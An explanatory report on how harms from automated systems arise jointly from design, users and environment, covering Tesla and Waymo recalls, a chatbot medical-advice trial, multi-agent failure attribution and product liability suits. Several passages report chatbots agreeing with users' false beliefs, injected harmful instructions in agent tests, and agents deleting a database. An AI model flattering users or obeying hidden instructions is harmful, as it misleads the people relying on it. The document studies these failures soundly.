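However, these drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were paying attention. Tesla's design also discouraged them from taking part in the driving. If a driver adjusted the steering, Autopilot resisted and then stopped steering, while the competing systems that NHTSA tested paused and resumed by themselves. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" might lead people to trust the system too much. It concluded that Tesla had matched "a weak driver engagement system with Autopilot's permissive operating capabilities".

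NHTSA called this interaction effect a safety defect. The NTSB treated inattention differently in its investigations of two earlier crashes in partly automated cars, in Florida and California, naming it as part of the probable cause. The agencies were looking at similar behaviour, but NHTSA regulates manufacturers and had to ask what a manufacturer could change. If a design predictably leads many drivers to stop watching the road, a regulator can treat their inattention as a consequence of the design.

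The weakest part of NHTSA's case is the lack of a reliable crash rate. Tesla mostly received data automatically from crashes in which an airbag or a similar device had deployed, and only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police involve an airbag deployment. NHTSA therefore compared Tesla with other manufacturers mainly on their designs and the circumstances of crashes. It has strong evidence that attentive drivers could have avoided many of these crashes, but weaker evidence of how often the same drivers would have crashed without Autopilot or with a competitor's system. Measuring an interaction effect requires that comparison.

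### Did the Autopilot recall work?

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and updated them over the internet. The update made some warnings larger, checked drivers more strictly just after they turned Autopilot on and when they approached traffic controls off the highway, and suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. It also added an optional setting that turned off the speed control too if the driver accidentally overrode the steering, so that the car slowed down noticeably.

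According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), almost 99 per cent of the cars had received the update by January 2026. This is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it does not show whether the update prevents crashes.

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed the original investigation and opened another into whether the update was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, breaks these crashes down by type, which allows a comparison with the earlier ones.

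| Type of crash | Share before the update (467 crashes) | Share after the update (20 crashes) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal collision | 45% | 45% |
| Loss of grip | 31% | 30% |
| Accidental override | 24% | 25% |

The mix of crash types hardly changed. If the update had been much better at preventing one type than the others, that type's share should have fallen. But the shares would look the same whether the update had reduced all three types equally or had no effect. Twenty crashes are also too few to reveal anything but a large shift. NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly distance its cars had driven with and without the update, which it would need to calculate crash rates.

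NHTSA's engineers covered the camera that watches the driver and found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began. The setting meant to deal with accidental overrides was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could turn it on or off, even while driving. The drivers who turn it on are probably not the ones who need it most. Tesla had also released a separate update to reduce crashes on slippery roads, and NHTSA wanted to know why it was not part of the recall.

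A simpler Tesla investigation ended without a recall. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that Tesla had improved how remotely driven cars detected obstacles, moving gates and blocked cameras. NHTSA closed the case because the incidents were rare and minor. These faults look more like fixable defects than anything in the Autopilot case. A count of recalls would miss them because the regulator also considers how much harm a fault does, so recalls are a poor guide to how common defects are.

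### Waymo and the school buses

In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, then drove on while the lights were still flashing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's own monitoring had detected an early case in September.

Waymo explained the cause of its recall in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. Its software had long included a feature to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025, Waymo released a new method for predicting what other road users would do. With both in place, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on.

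Waymo recalled the software as defective, which it was in the everyday sense, but the fault arose from a combination of two features, one of which had not caused this behaviour before. Waymo's repair gave waiting for a school bus priority over keeping out of the way, so one change was meant to be enough. Waymo left the form's "description of the cause" box blank and put the explanation in the box describing the defect, so someone who collected only the stated causes from such forms would miss it.

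Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November 2025. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes, including one in which a student was still in the road. According to the district's letter to Waymo, quoted in The Robot Report, five of the 19 came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem.

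In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the repair had failed. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The update may have removed the original fault only in some situations, or it may have worked while something else in the software produced the same behaviour. NHTSA plans to assess the repair and look for the causes of the later incidents.

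Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires someone to notice the violation and pursue it. The number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars encountered, and how many they passed, would be better evidence. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, so it evidently considers such rates relevant.

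In two other cases, Waymo restricted its cars before it had a full repair. After problems around construction zones, it limited freeway driving until it could identify the root causes. NHTSA's recall record shows that Waymo began updating the software on 16 June 2026 and started returning to freeways nine days later. Its cars could also slow down for a flooded road and then drive into the water. By 20 April 2026, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, but NHTSA recorded the final remedy as still in development. A company can impose such restrictions quickly because it only needs to know roughly where the software fails, not why.

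### Too many requests for help

A power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo cars stalled in the streets. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The outage produced so many requests at once that responses were slow, and the waiting cars held up traffic.

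If this explanation is right, the stalled cars are a clearer interaction effect than the school-bus case. Asking for help at a dark junction is sensible for one car, and a test with one car would probably have gone well. The problem was that many cars asked the same small group of people at once. Waymo could fix this by having the cars ask less often or by making sure that enough staff could answer. But the explanation comes from the company itself, so it calls for the same caution as the chatbot postmortems. An outside investigator would want to know how long each car waited, and whether any stalled without asking for help.

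### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of safety problems with medical devices, many of them from manufacturers. In *More than algorithms*, Lyell and colleagues (2023) studied reports about devices that use machine learning and separated problems with the device from problems with how people used it. Most were device problems, and many of these concerned the data going into the algorithm, such as a poor image, rather than the algorithm itself. Problems with use were rare but much more likely to involve harm.

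It doesn't follow that use problems cause most of the harm. Suppose that 90 of 100 reports concern the device and 10 concern its use, and that harm occurs in 10 per cent of the device cases and 40 per cent of the use cases. These numbers are invented, but they have the same general pattern:

90 × 0.10 = 9 harmed by device problems

10 × 0.40 = 4 harmed by use problems

Use problems are four times as likely as device problems to hurt someone, but device problems hurt more than twice as many people in total. A hospital deciding which new report to read first should look at the risk per case. A regulator looking for the most preventable harm should start with the totals, then estimate how much of each a repair would prevent. In the Autopilot data, frontal collisions rank first on both measures, since they were the deadliest type per crash and accounted for all the deaths among the three main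 types.

Reporting habits could also exaggerate the pattern. A manufacturer can record a failed scan even if nobody was hurt, because the device may log the failure automatically. If a doctor misreads a correct result and a colleague notices in time, there may be nothing to log and little reason to tell the FDA. Harmless mistakes in using a device would then go unreported more often than harmless device faults, which would make use problems look rarer and more dangerous than they are.

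Unlike an NTSB investigation, the FDA's collection relies on what reporters choose to submit. In Tempe, the operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's records contradicted her, and records from the streaming service showed what she had been watching. An analyst who has only a written report of a medical incident usually can't check it against other records, so whether the incident is classified as a device problem or a use problem may depend on who wrote the report.

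## What controlled experiments show about joint causes

Researchers running an experiment can measure joint causes that an investigator of a single incident has to infer, because they can set up the same situation hundreds of times and change one part of it. After the Tempe crash, Volvo's engineers could rerun the last seconds in simulation, but nobody could repeat the drive with a different operator.

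### Medical advice from a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave written medical scenarios to 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose a course of action on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group relied on internet searches or their own knowledge.

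| At least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

People using a model were worse at naming a relevant condition than people without one. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the control group, which implies that a little under half of the controls did so. People with a model therefore failed more often than either the model alone or people with the usual alternatives, which fits the definition of an interaction effect. When choosing a course of action, users also did worse than the models alone, with under 44.2 per cent correct compared with 56.3 per cent, but they did about as well as the controls.

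The table shows two losses of similar size, averaging about 26 percentage points before the model mentioned a relevant condition and at least 34 more between the conversation and the final answer. To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out some of the information needed for a diagnosis, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those.

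The models' answers seem to have contributed to the second loss, in which users had a correct suggestion on the screen and didn't use it. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34 per cent of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7 per cent were correct, so users did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but the model's advice was to seek emergency care in one case and to lie down in a dark room in the other.

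If these had been real patients, investigators would probably have blamed the model for what happened to the one in the dark room, and the user in a case where someone forgot to mention a symptom. The overall result differed little among the three models. The trial used the same kind of chat window throughout, so it can't show how much a better interface would have helped.

A developer who had tested only the models would have missed the problem. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20 per cent on the scenario. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often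 than real people did. Their scores also didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models with much better ones. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 80.2 per cent on a difficult set of medical questions with images, against 62.3 and 55.0 per cent for two earlier Claude models. Bean and colleagues expected such gains but were unsure whether they would help real users. The models in the trial already named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases when they had the whole scenario, so more medical knowledge could raise that figure by only about 5 points. The other 60 points depend on the conversation. Newer models may well be better at asking about missing symptoms, but exam scores don't measure this. Claude Fable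 5 also declined to answer benchmark questions much more often than its predecessors, and if it did the same with patients, the conversation could fail in a new way.

Participants in the trial weren't ill. They were paid £2.25 to imagine a situation, without pain or fear, and the scenarios covered mostly common conditions. The trial is strong evidence that this interaction effect exists and was large for the models tested, but it doesn't show how many people have been harmed by asking a chatbot about their symptoms.

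### Recommendations and viewers' choices

Critics have accused YouTube of leading viewers towards extreme videos, while others think its recommendations mostly give people what they already want. Early studies reached different conclusions because each group of researchers, like Rothman and Greenland's two farmers, saw only one of these two factors vary. Some set up accounts that clicked on recommendations by a fixed rule, and found that the recommendations were ideologically biased. Others followed real viewers for months and found that they didn't watch more radical videos over time.

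*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combined the two methods. The researchers chose 125 real viewing histories and created four automated accounts for each. All four watched the same 60 videos that the real person had watched, so YouTube had the same information about each account. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history, while the other three followed recommendations, for example by always playing the first video in the sidebar. The researchers treated the difference between the two paths as the effect of the person's own preferences.

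The accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were, on average, less partisan than those the real people had watched. The gap was small for people who mostly watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. In a second experiment, some accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. The sidebar almost stopped recommending far-right videos within about 30 videos, though the homepage took longer.

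This is good evidence against the simple claim that the algorithm pulls everyone towards extremes. It is weaker evidence about what viewers would prefer without an algorithm, because the real people chose their videos while YouTube was recommending videos to them. Some of what the researchers count as preference may therefore result from earlier recommendations. Automated accounts also can't capture how a persuasive video might change a viewer's mind.

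The researchers took 93 of the 125 histories from a far-right group that made up only 1.12 per cent of their larger sample, so that they had enough heavy partisans to study. An average over the 125 therefore doesn't represent YouTube's viewers as a whole. It also doesn't rule out the reported recommendations of election-fraud videos to people who doubted the result, since the recommender could moderate most people's viewing and still make those recommendations.

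The viewing histories date from 2021 and 2022, so the figures describe YouTube as it was then. More importantly, Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared different ways of using one recommender, not different recommenders. Measuring the effect of a change to the algorithm would require randomly assigning real users to different versions and tracking what they watch and believe, which YouTube is in the best position to do.

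### Agreement and false beliefs

A chatbot and a user can influence each other within a single conversation. Several people in the medical trial mainly asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which limited the answers they could get. One participant explained a decision by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A user who becomes more certain after a chatbot confirms an explanation they suggested may phrase the next question in a way that invites more agreement.

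A calculation with invented numbers shows how fast this could work. Suppose someone gives a false belief a 20 per cent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. They assume that the chatbot agrees with true claims twice as often as with false ones, so each time it agrees, they double the odds. After four agreements, the odds are:

(1/4) × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 equal a probability of 80 per cent. But if the chatbot agrees with almost anything, its agreement carries no information, and the person's estimate should stay at 20 per cent.

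Users become falsely certain only when the chatbot is agreeable and they take its agreement as evidence. Their certainty would stop rising if the model disagreed with false claims, or if they knew that it agreed with everyone. However, a test that asks the model one neutral question would probably not reveal the problem.

Some experiments suggest that models may also have trouble correcting their own earlier mistakes. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment in which Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues put the same wrong claims into reasoning about maths and logic, presenting them either as the model's own earlier thoughts or as coming from the user, a tool or the model's memory. Models openly corrected a claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from elsewhere. A chatbot that has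 agreed with a user's false belief might be similarly slow to correct it, although a wrong step in a proof is quite different from a belief that matters to someone.

Researchers could measure the feedback directly by varying both sides of the interaction. In chats with stored memory, Xiao and colleagues corrected the question, the memory or both, then let the conversation continue. The same design could pair agreeable or candid chatbots with users who do or don't know how often the chatbot agrees. Simulated users would make the experiment much cheaper, but Bean and colleagues' work with simulated patients is a reason not to rely on them.

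### Changes to groups of agents

When several agents share a task, developers can change the instructions or the division of work without changing the model. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures in such systems into 14 types across three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the work. The latest version of the paper's collection, MAST, has 1,642 records of runs. But many of the same failures appear in runs that succeeded, so finding one in a failed run doesn't establish that it caused the run to fail.

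The researchers then tried to repair some of the systems. ChatDev, in which agents play the staff of a software company, originally completed 25.0 per cent of 32 tasks. This rose to 34.4 per cent with better prompts and 40.6 per cent with a new structure. The way the agents were organised therefore seems to have caused some failures that an observer might have blamed on the model.

The percentages make the gains look firmer than they are, because they correspond to 8, 11 and 13 tasks. Suppose the new structure solved five extra tasks and lost none of the original eight. If the change had no real effect, each of the five differences would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability that all five would go the same way is:

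2 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.06

That is suggestive but not conclusive, and it is the most favourable case. In another system, AG2, the results depended on which model the agents used, and one of the gains from a new structure was too small to distinguish from chance. If a structure helps one model and not another, the benefit is an interaction effect, and a developer who upgrades the model may need to test the structure again. ChatDev still failed 19 of the 32 tasks, so neither repair was close to complete.

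Other researchers have changed the agents' environment instead of the agents. Song, Jayarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, studied 142 failed tasks and found that agents often couldn't find the information they needed, follow the constraints of a task or cope with large amounts of data. Changing the environment to make these things easier raised average success by between 6.7 and 12.5 per cent across five sets of tests. An engineer could have described the original failures as weaknesses of the model, and a better model might have coped, but improving the environment also helped.

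An agent can also make its own later tasks harder by damaging the software it works on. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment by Jin and colleagues in which coding agents had to fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9 per cent of the bugs when the researchers reset the software to a correct state before each one, but only 36.5 per cent when the agents had to continue from their own earlier work. A company that tested the agents on one bug at a time would overestimate how well they did on a long job, much as a developer who tested the medical models without patients would have overestimated those models.

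The record of what other agents have done can affect an agent's behaviour as much as the state of the software. Jiayuan Liu and colleagues had agents play repeated games in which they could cooperate or take advantage of each other. With a genuine record of earlier rounds, one model cooperated 6.9 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced almost all of an 80-round record with invented rounds of cooperation, this rose to 97.4 per cent. The effect was smaller for weaker models. An investigator who saw only the uncooperative agents might well have concluded that the model was selfish. The result makes it more plausible that messages from other agents changed how OpenAI's agents behaved before the attack on Hugging Face, although a game with a few moves is far simpler than a break-in.

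### Tracing a failure to one step

Developers usually can't run an experiment for every failure, so they would like a program to read the log and identify the step to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark for this task, Who&When, built from the failures of 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, people marked the agent responsible and the decisive error, meaning the earliest step where correcting the mistake would have turned failure into success. The best automated method identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time but the right step only 14.2 per cent.

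Newer models do much better, though they still miss about half of the decisive steps. *CatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 identified 45 per cent, and that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 identified between 45 and 50 per cent in repeated runs. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues used a small model's internal signals to identify 47.6 per cent in the software-designed systems and 34.5 per cent in the human-designed ones. These figures come from different selections of logs, and the last is based on only about 29 logs, so small differences between them mean little.

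Root causes are hard to identify partly because the first mistake is often not the most visible one. In one log from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page. It then spent many steps trying to recover, and those steps look worse than the click. The researchers' method scores how unusual each step is, then shifts some of the blame for that step to the earlier steps it drew on.

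A more basic problem with the benchmark may be that it allows only one right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts independently marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2 per cent were marked by all three, and 56.1 per cent were marked by only one. Some of the disagreement was about what the agents should have been doing. If the agents started by writing code, an expert who expected them to search the web first would see an error, while one who thought either approach was fine would not.

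In and colleagues conclude that the low scores on Who&When reflect the benchmark's assumptions more than any weakness in the models. They are probably right that the benchmark marks some reasonable answers as wrong. But they measured how well models matched the experts' rankings, and experts can agree on a step that made no difference to the outcome. Neither benchmark tested the answers by correcting the steps and running the agents again.

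Naming a single decisive step is harder to defend when a failure has joint causes. Suppose one agent enters a wrong figure at step 3 and another, whose job is to check it, approves it at step 9. Correcting either step would have saved the run, but step 3 is the decisive error under Who&When's definition because it came first. The missed check would go unrecorded, although fixing it might prevent many other failures. If two unrelated errors would each have ruined the result, correcting only one would not have saved the run, so no step would count as decisive.

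*Who&When Pro* (2026) removes the uncertainty about what caused each failure by creating the failures deliberately. It replayed the start of a successful run exactly, inserted one error and let the run continue, producing 12,326 failures. This is a much better test of whether a program can find an inserted error, but it is less informative about joint causes because every failure began with a single change.

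The step that needs repair may lie outside the agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking the test and the environment first, since an outdated file or a wrong permission can make a correct action look like a mistake. The engineer then changes the agent, the surrounding software or the environment, one at a time, to see which change makes the failure disappear. If the evidence still fits several causes, the engineer should record the cause as unresolved.

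### Rerunning a real failure

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody can establish why an agent failed just by reading the log, because a reader can't tell a cause from something that was merely present. They want researchers to save the state of a run partway through, change only the suspected part of the history, and let the same agent continue. They had two AI coders search 41 papers on agent failures for studies that restored a working state and continued the same agent. One coder found one such study and the other found three.

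Pakhomov and Nijkamp show how labels alone can mislead. In a set of safety tests called ActBench, attackers hide harmful instructions in material that an agent reads. About 85 per cent of the successful attacks came through the responses of online services, but about 85 per cent of the test tasks that Pakhomov and Nijkamp could label delivered the attack that way, so the figure mostly reflects how the test's makers built it. After adjusting for other differences, they found no clear evidence that service responses were more or less dangerous than local files. Counts in incident databases can mislead in the same way.

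A rerun can also fail to reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each one several times and continued with a fixed set of actions. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved files left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

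An investigator who compared only the copies would have concluded that the rerun was faithful. Comparing the final results would not have revealed the error either, because they happened to be the same in every case. The test did not involve a language model, and it is unclear how much such differences would change a model's behaviour. Still, the test gives companies a reason to record whatever determined the chance events in the original run, in addition to the records that Ezell and colleagues want them to keep.

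An exact replay may be impossible with a model that runs on a company's servers, because the same request can produce different answers. Investigators would then have to continue the run many times with the suspected cause and many times without it, and compare the failure rates. If an agent deletes a database in 30 of 100 continuations with broad permissions and an ambiguous instruction, but in 2 of 100 when investigators change either one, they have measured a joint cause of that incident. To estimate how many other incidents it explains, they would still need to check the deployer's logs for how often users give such instructions to agents with such permissions.

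## How law assigns responsibility for defects and interactions

After investigators find several causes for a harm, a court may still have to decide who must pay for it. The court can't repeat the events with a different chatbot to see whether a person would still have died, so it relies on tests that judges and legislators first developed for cars, drugs and machinery. Under most of these tests, the person suing doesn't have to prove that one part alone caused the harm. A company also gains little by showing that its users contributed to the harm if it should have expected what they did.

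### Four routes to liability

Under American law, a person injured by a product has four main ways to sue. Many courts take their definitions of the three kinds of product defect from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), a summary of the law by the judges, lawyers and academics of the American Law Institute.

| Route | What the injured person has to show | Treatment of a cause shared by user, platform and model |
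|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | The product departed from its own design | Suits a lone fault, but not parts that worked as designed and clashed |
| Design defect | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk (some states ask what consumers expect instead) | The designer had to plan for foreseeable users and foreseeable software around the product |
| Failure to warn | The company gave no adequate warning of a foreseeable risk | Includes risks that arise only in combination |
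| Negligence | The company did not take reasonable care | Several companies and the user can all be negligent at once |

A manufacturing defect is the nearest legal equivalent of a fixable defect. The usual example is a cracked bottle, for which the manufacturer is liable however carefully it inspected its bottles. Software rarely has manufacturing defects because every copy is the same. The bug that garbled ChatGPT's answers in February 2024 comes close, since the software departed from what its engineers intended. But behaviour learned in training is part of every copy of a model, so a lawyer would normally challenge it as a design defect.

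Courts have long accepted that a design can be defective because of what people will predictably do with it. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a driver argued that the steering column of his Corvair had made his injuries worse in a head-on collision. General Motors replied that cars are not meant for collisions. The appeal court held that collisions are foreseeable, so a manufacturer must take reasonable care to protect people in a collision even if its design did not cause it.

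*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) is closer to the AI cases. Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed, and according to the parents who sued, many users believed the app would reward them for exceeding 100 miles an hour. Three young men died in a car that had reached 123 mph, shortly after one of them opened the filter. The filter worked correctly and would have been harmless on a train. A federal appeal court let the parents sue for negligent design, rejecting Snap's defence under Section 230, a law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The court didn't decide whether the filter was defective.

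A company cannot defend itself merely by showing that an interaction effect caused the harm. It would also have to show, for example, that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the interaction or that no reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm.

The injured person also has to prove causation, usually by the counterfactual test, which more than one cause can pass. A later event relieves the company of liability only if a court considers it independent and unforeseeable enough to be a "superseding cause".

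Juries in most American states can divide responsibility among everyone at fault. In 2019 a driver using Tesla's Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit two people beside a parked vehicle, killing one. In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla liable, assigning it 33 per cent of the responsibility and the driver 67 per cent. The jury awarded about $129 million in compensation, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

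These percentages compare how blameworthy the parties were and do not measure causation. Causal shares, as in Rothman and Greenland's cancer example, need not add up to 100 percent.

A plaintiff can make several kinds of legal claim in one lawsuit. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a state lawsuit that combines negligence, strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness), misrepresentation and public nuisance in ten counts. Florida can therefore argue both that ChatGPT is badly designed and that OpenAI behaved badly in selling it, without deciding in advance which will be easier to prove.

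### The chatbot death cases

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. She alleged that the company had designed the characters to seem human, marketed the app to children without adequate protection, and failed to warn parents.

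In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it.

That distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check, which is a feature of the platform. It is harder to apply to a character's reply, because the words are expression but the training that made them likely was a design choice. If courts strictly separate expression from design, injured people will have a better chance of suing over the platform than over the model, even when both contributed.

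In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle the case, along with similar ones in other states, on undisclosed terms. Conway's ruling is influential, but it only allowed the claims to proceed. Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in California that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI* they allege design defects, failure to warn and negligence. They say ChatGPT's memory, humanlike manner and habit of agreeing with him deepened his dependence on it. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nothing ended the conversations. Their claims concern the combination of a vulnerable user, a model inclined to agree, and a platform that stored what he had told it and kept the exchange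 going.

In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI attributed the death at least partly to Raine's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT. It pointed out that its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited anyone from bypassing its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

OpenAI's argument from its terms of use is weak under the foreseeability test, because the company knew that teenagers used ChatGPT and that people evaded its safeguards. The argument would be weaker still if the parents prove their allegation that ChatGPT itself suggested the pretext their son used. The 100 referrals are a better defence, since they suggest that one obvious alternative design, a chatbot that recommends help, was already in place and had not prevented the death. But the referrals could also support the parents, because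 if the software could detect danger that often, OpenAI could have made it end the conversation or alert someone.

OpenAI had also publicly acknowledged, on the day the parents sued, that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which is an interaction between the model and the way people use it. The date OpenAI learned of this matters a great deal in court, because a company cannot call an interaction unforeseeable once it knows about it.

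Families will find causation harder to prove. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation, though they make exceptions, for instance if the defendant had a duty to prevent it. Families also lack a good comparison group. Someone in despair may talk to a chatbot more because of the despair, so a long record of conversations before a death doesn't show what would have happened without them. OpenAI has the data to compare how similar users fared before and after it changed its safeguards, but families can get it only through the court.

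### The European Union's new rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the European Union's 1985 product liability directive, and member states must apply the new rules from 9 December 2026. Under both directives, a manufacturer of a defective product is liable even if it was not careless. The new Directive treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, instead of dividing defects into three kinds as American law does.

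Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software now counts as a product. The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the rules, confirm that this includes AI systems, whether people install them or use them over the internet, and that an AI provider is a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

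Information is not a product, however. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian newspaper was not liable under the old directive for a health column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours when it should have been minutes. A chatbot's developer might argue that bad medical advice is also just information. That argument could succeed, but a chatbot's answer, unlike the fixed text of a newspaper column, is the output of software, which the new directive's recitals describe as able to cause damage "through its execution".

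In deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider several matters that bear directly on interactions:

- **Foreseeable use.** This includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration or the behaviour of children. A long list of warnings does not make a defective product safe.
- **Other products.** The court considers how other products that people can be expected to use with this one may affect it, for example in a smart home. The maker of a safe heater could therefore be liable if it becomes dangerous when a common controller is connected to it.
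- **Learning after sale.** A manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for harm from that behaviour.

The Directive's wording on other products covers how they affect the product in question, not how it affects them. If a voice assistant makes another manufacturer's heater dangerous, the injured person would have to show that the assistant was unsafe or that it counted as a component of the heater. A digital service is a component if the product needs it for one of its functions and the product's manufacturer supplied it or agreed to the connection. Making the connection technically possible does not by itself count as agreement.

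Manufacturers normally escape liability if they show that a defect probably arose after the sale. They can't use this defence if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update that was within their control. Most AI developers can still update their systems after the sale, so they could not use it for a model that was safe in January but dangerous after a change in June. Unless a member state has removed the defence, a developer can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That means the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, even if the company was unaware of it.

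### Evidence and shared causes

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But someone who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, including documents it has to compile for the purpose. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product obviously malfunctions in normal use or breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. For example, a product can break such a rule if it isn't equipped to keep logs that the law requires.

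If the court finds a defect and the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes, it also presumes that the defect caused the damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The recitals give the example of a claimant having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

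Suppose a chatbot told someone with a dangerous bleed around the brain to lie down in a dark room, as one did in Bean and colleagues' trial. The patient's lawyers could ask for the conversation, the safety tests and the rates of similar errors. If this evidence were too technical to settle whether the advice caused the injury, the court could presume that it did once the lawyers had shown that it probably had. The developer could answer that the patient had left out an important symptom, which might reduce its liability if the omission was the patient's fault. But it would have to address the evidence that users often leave out symptoms.

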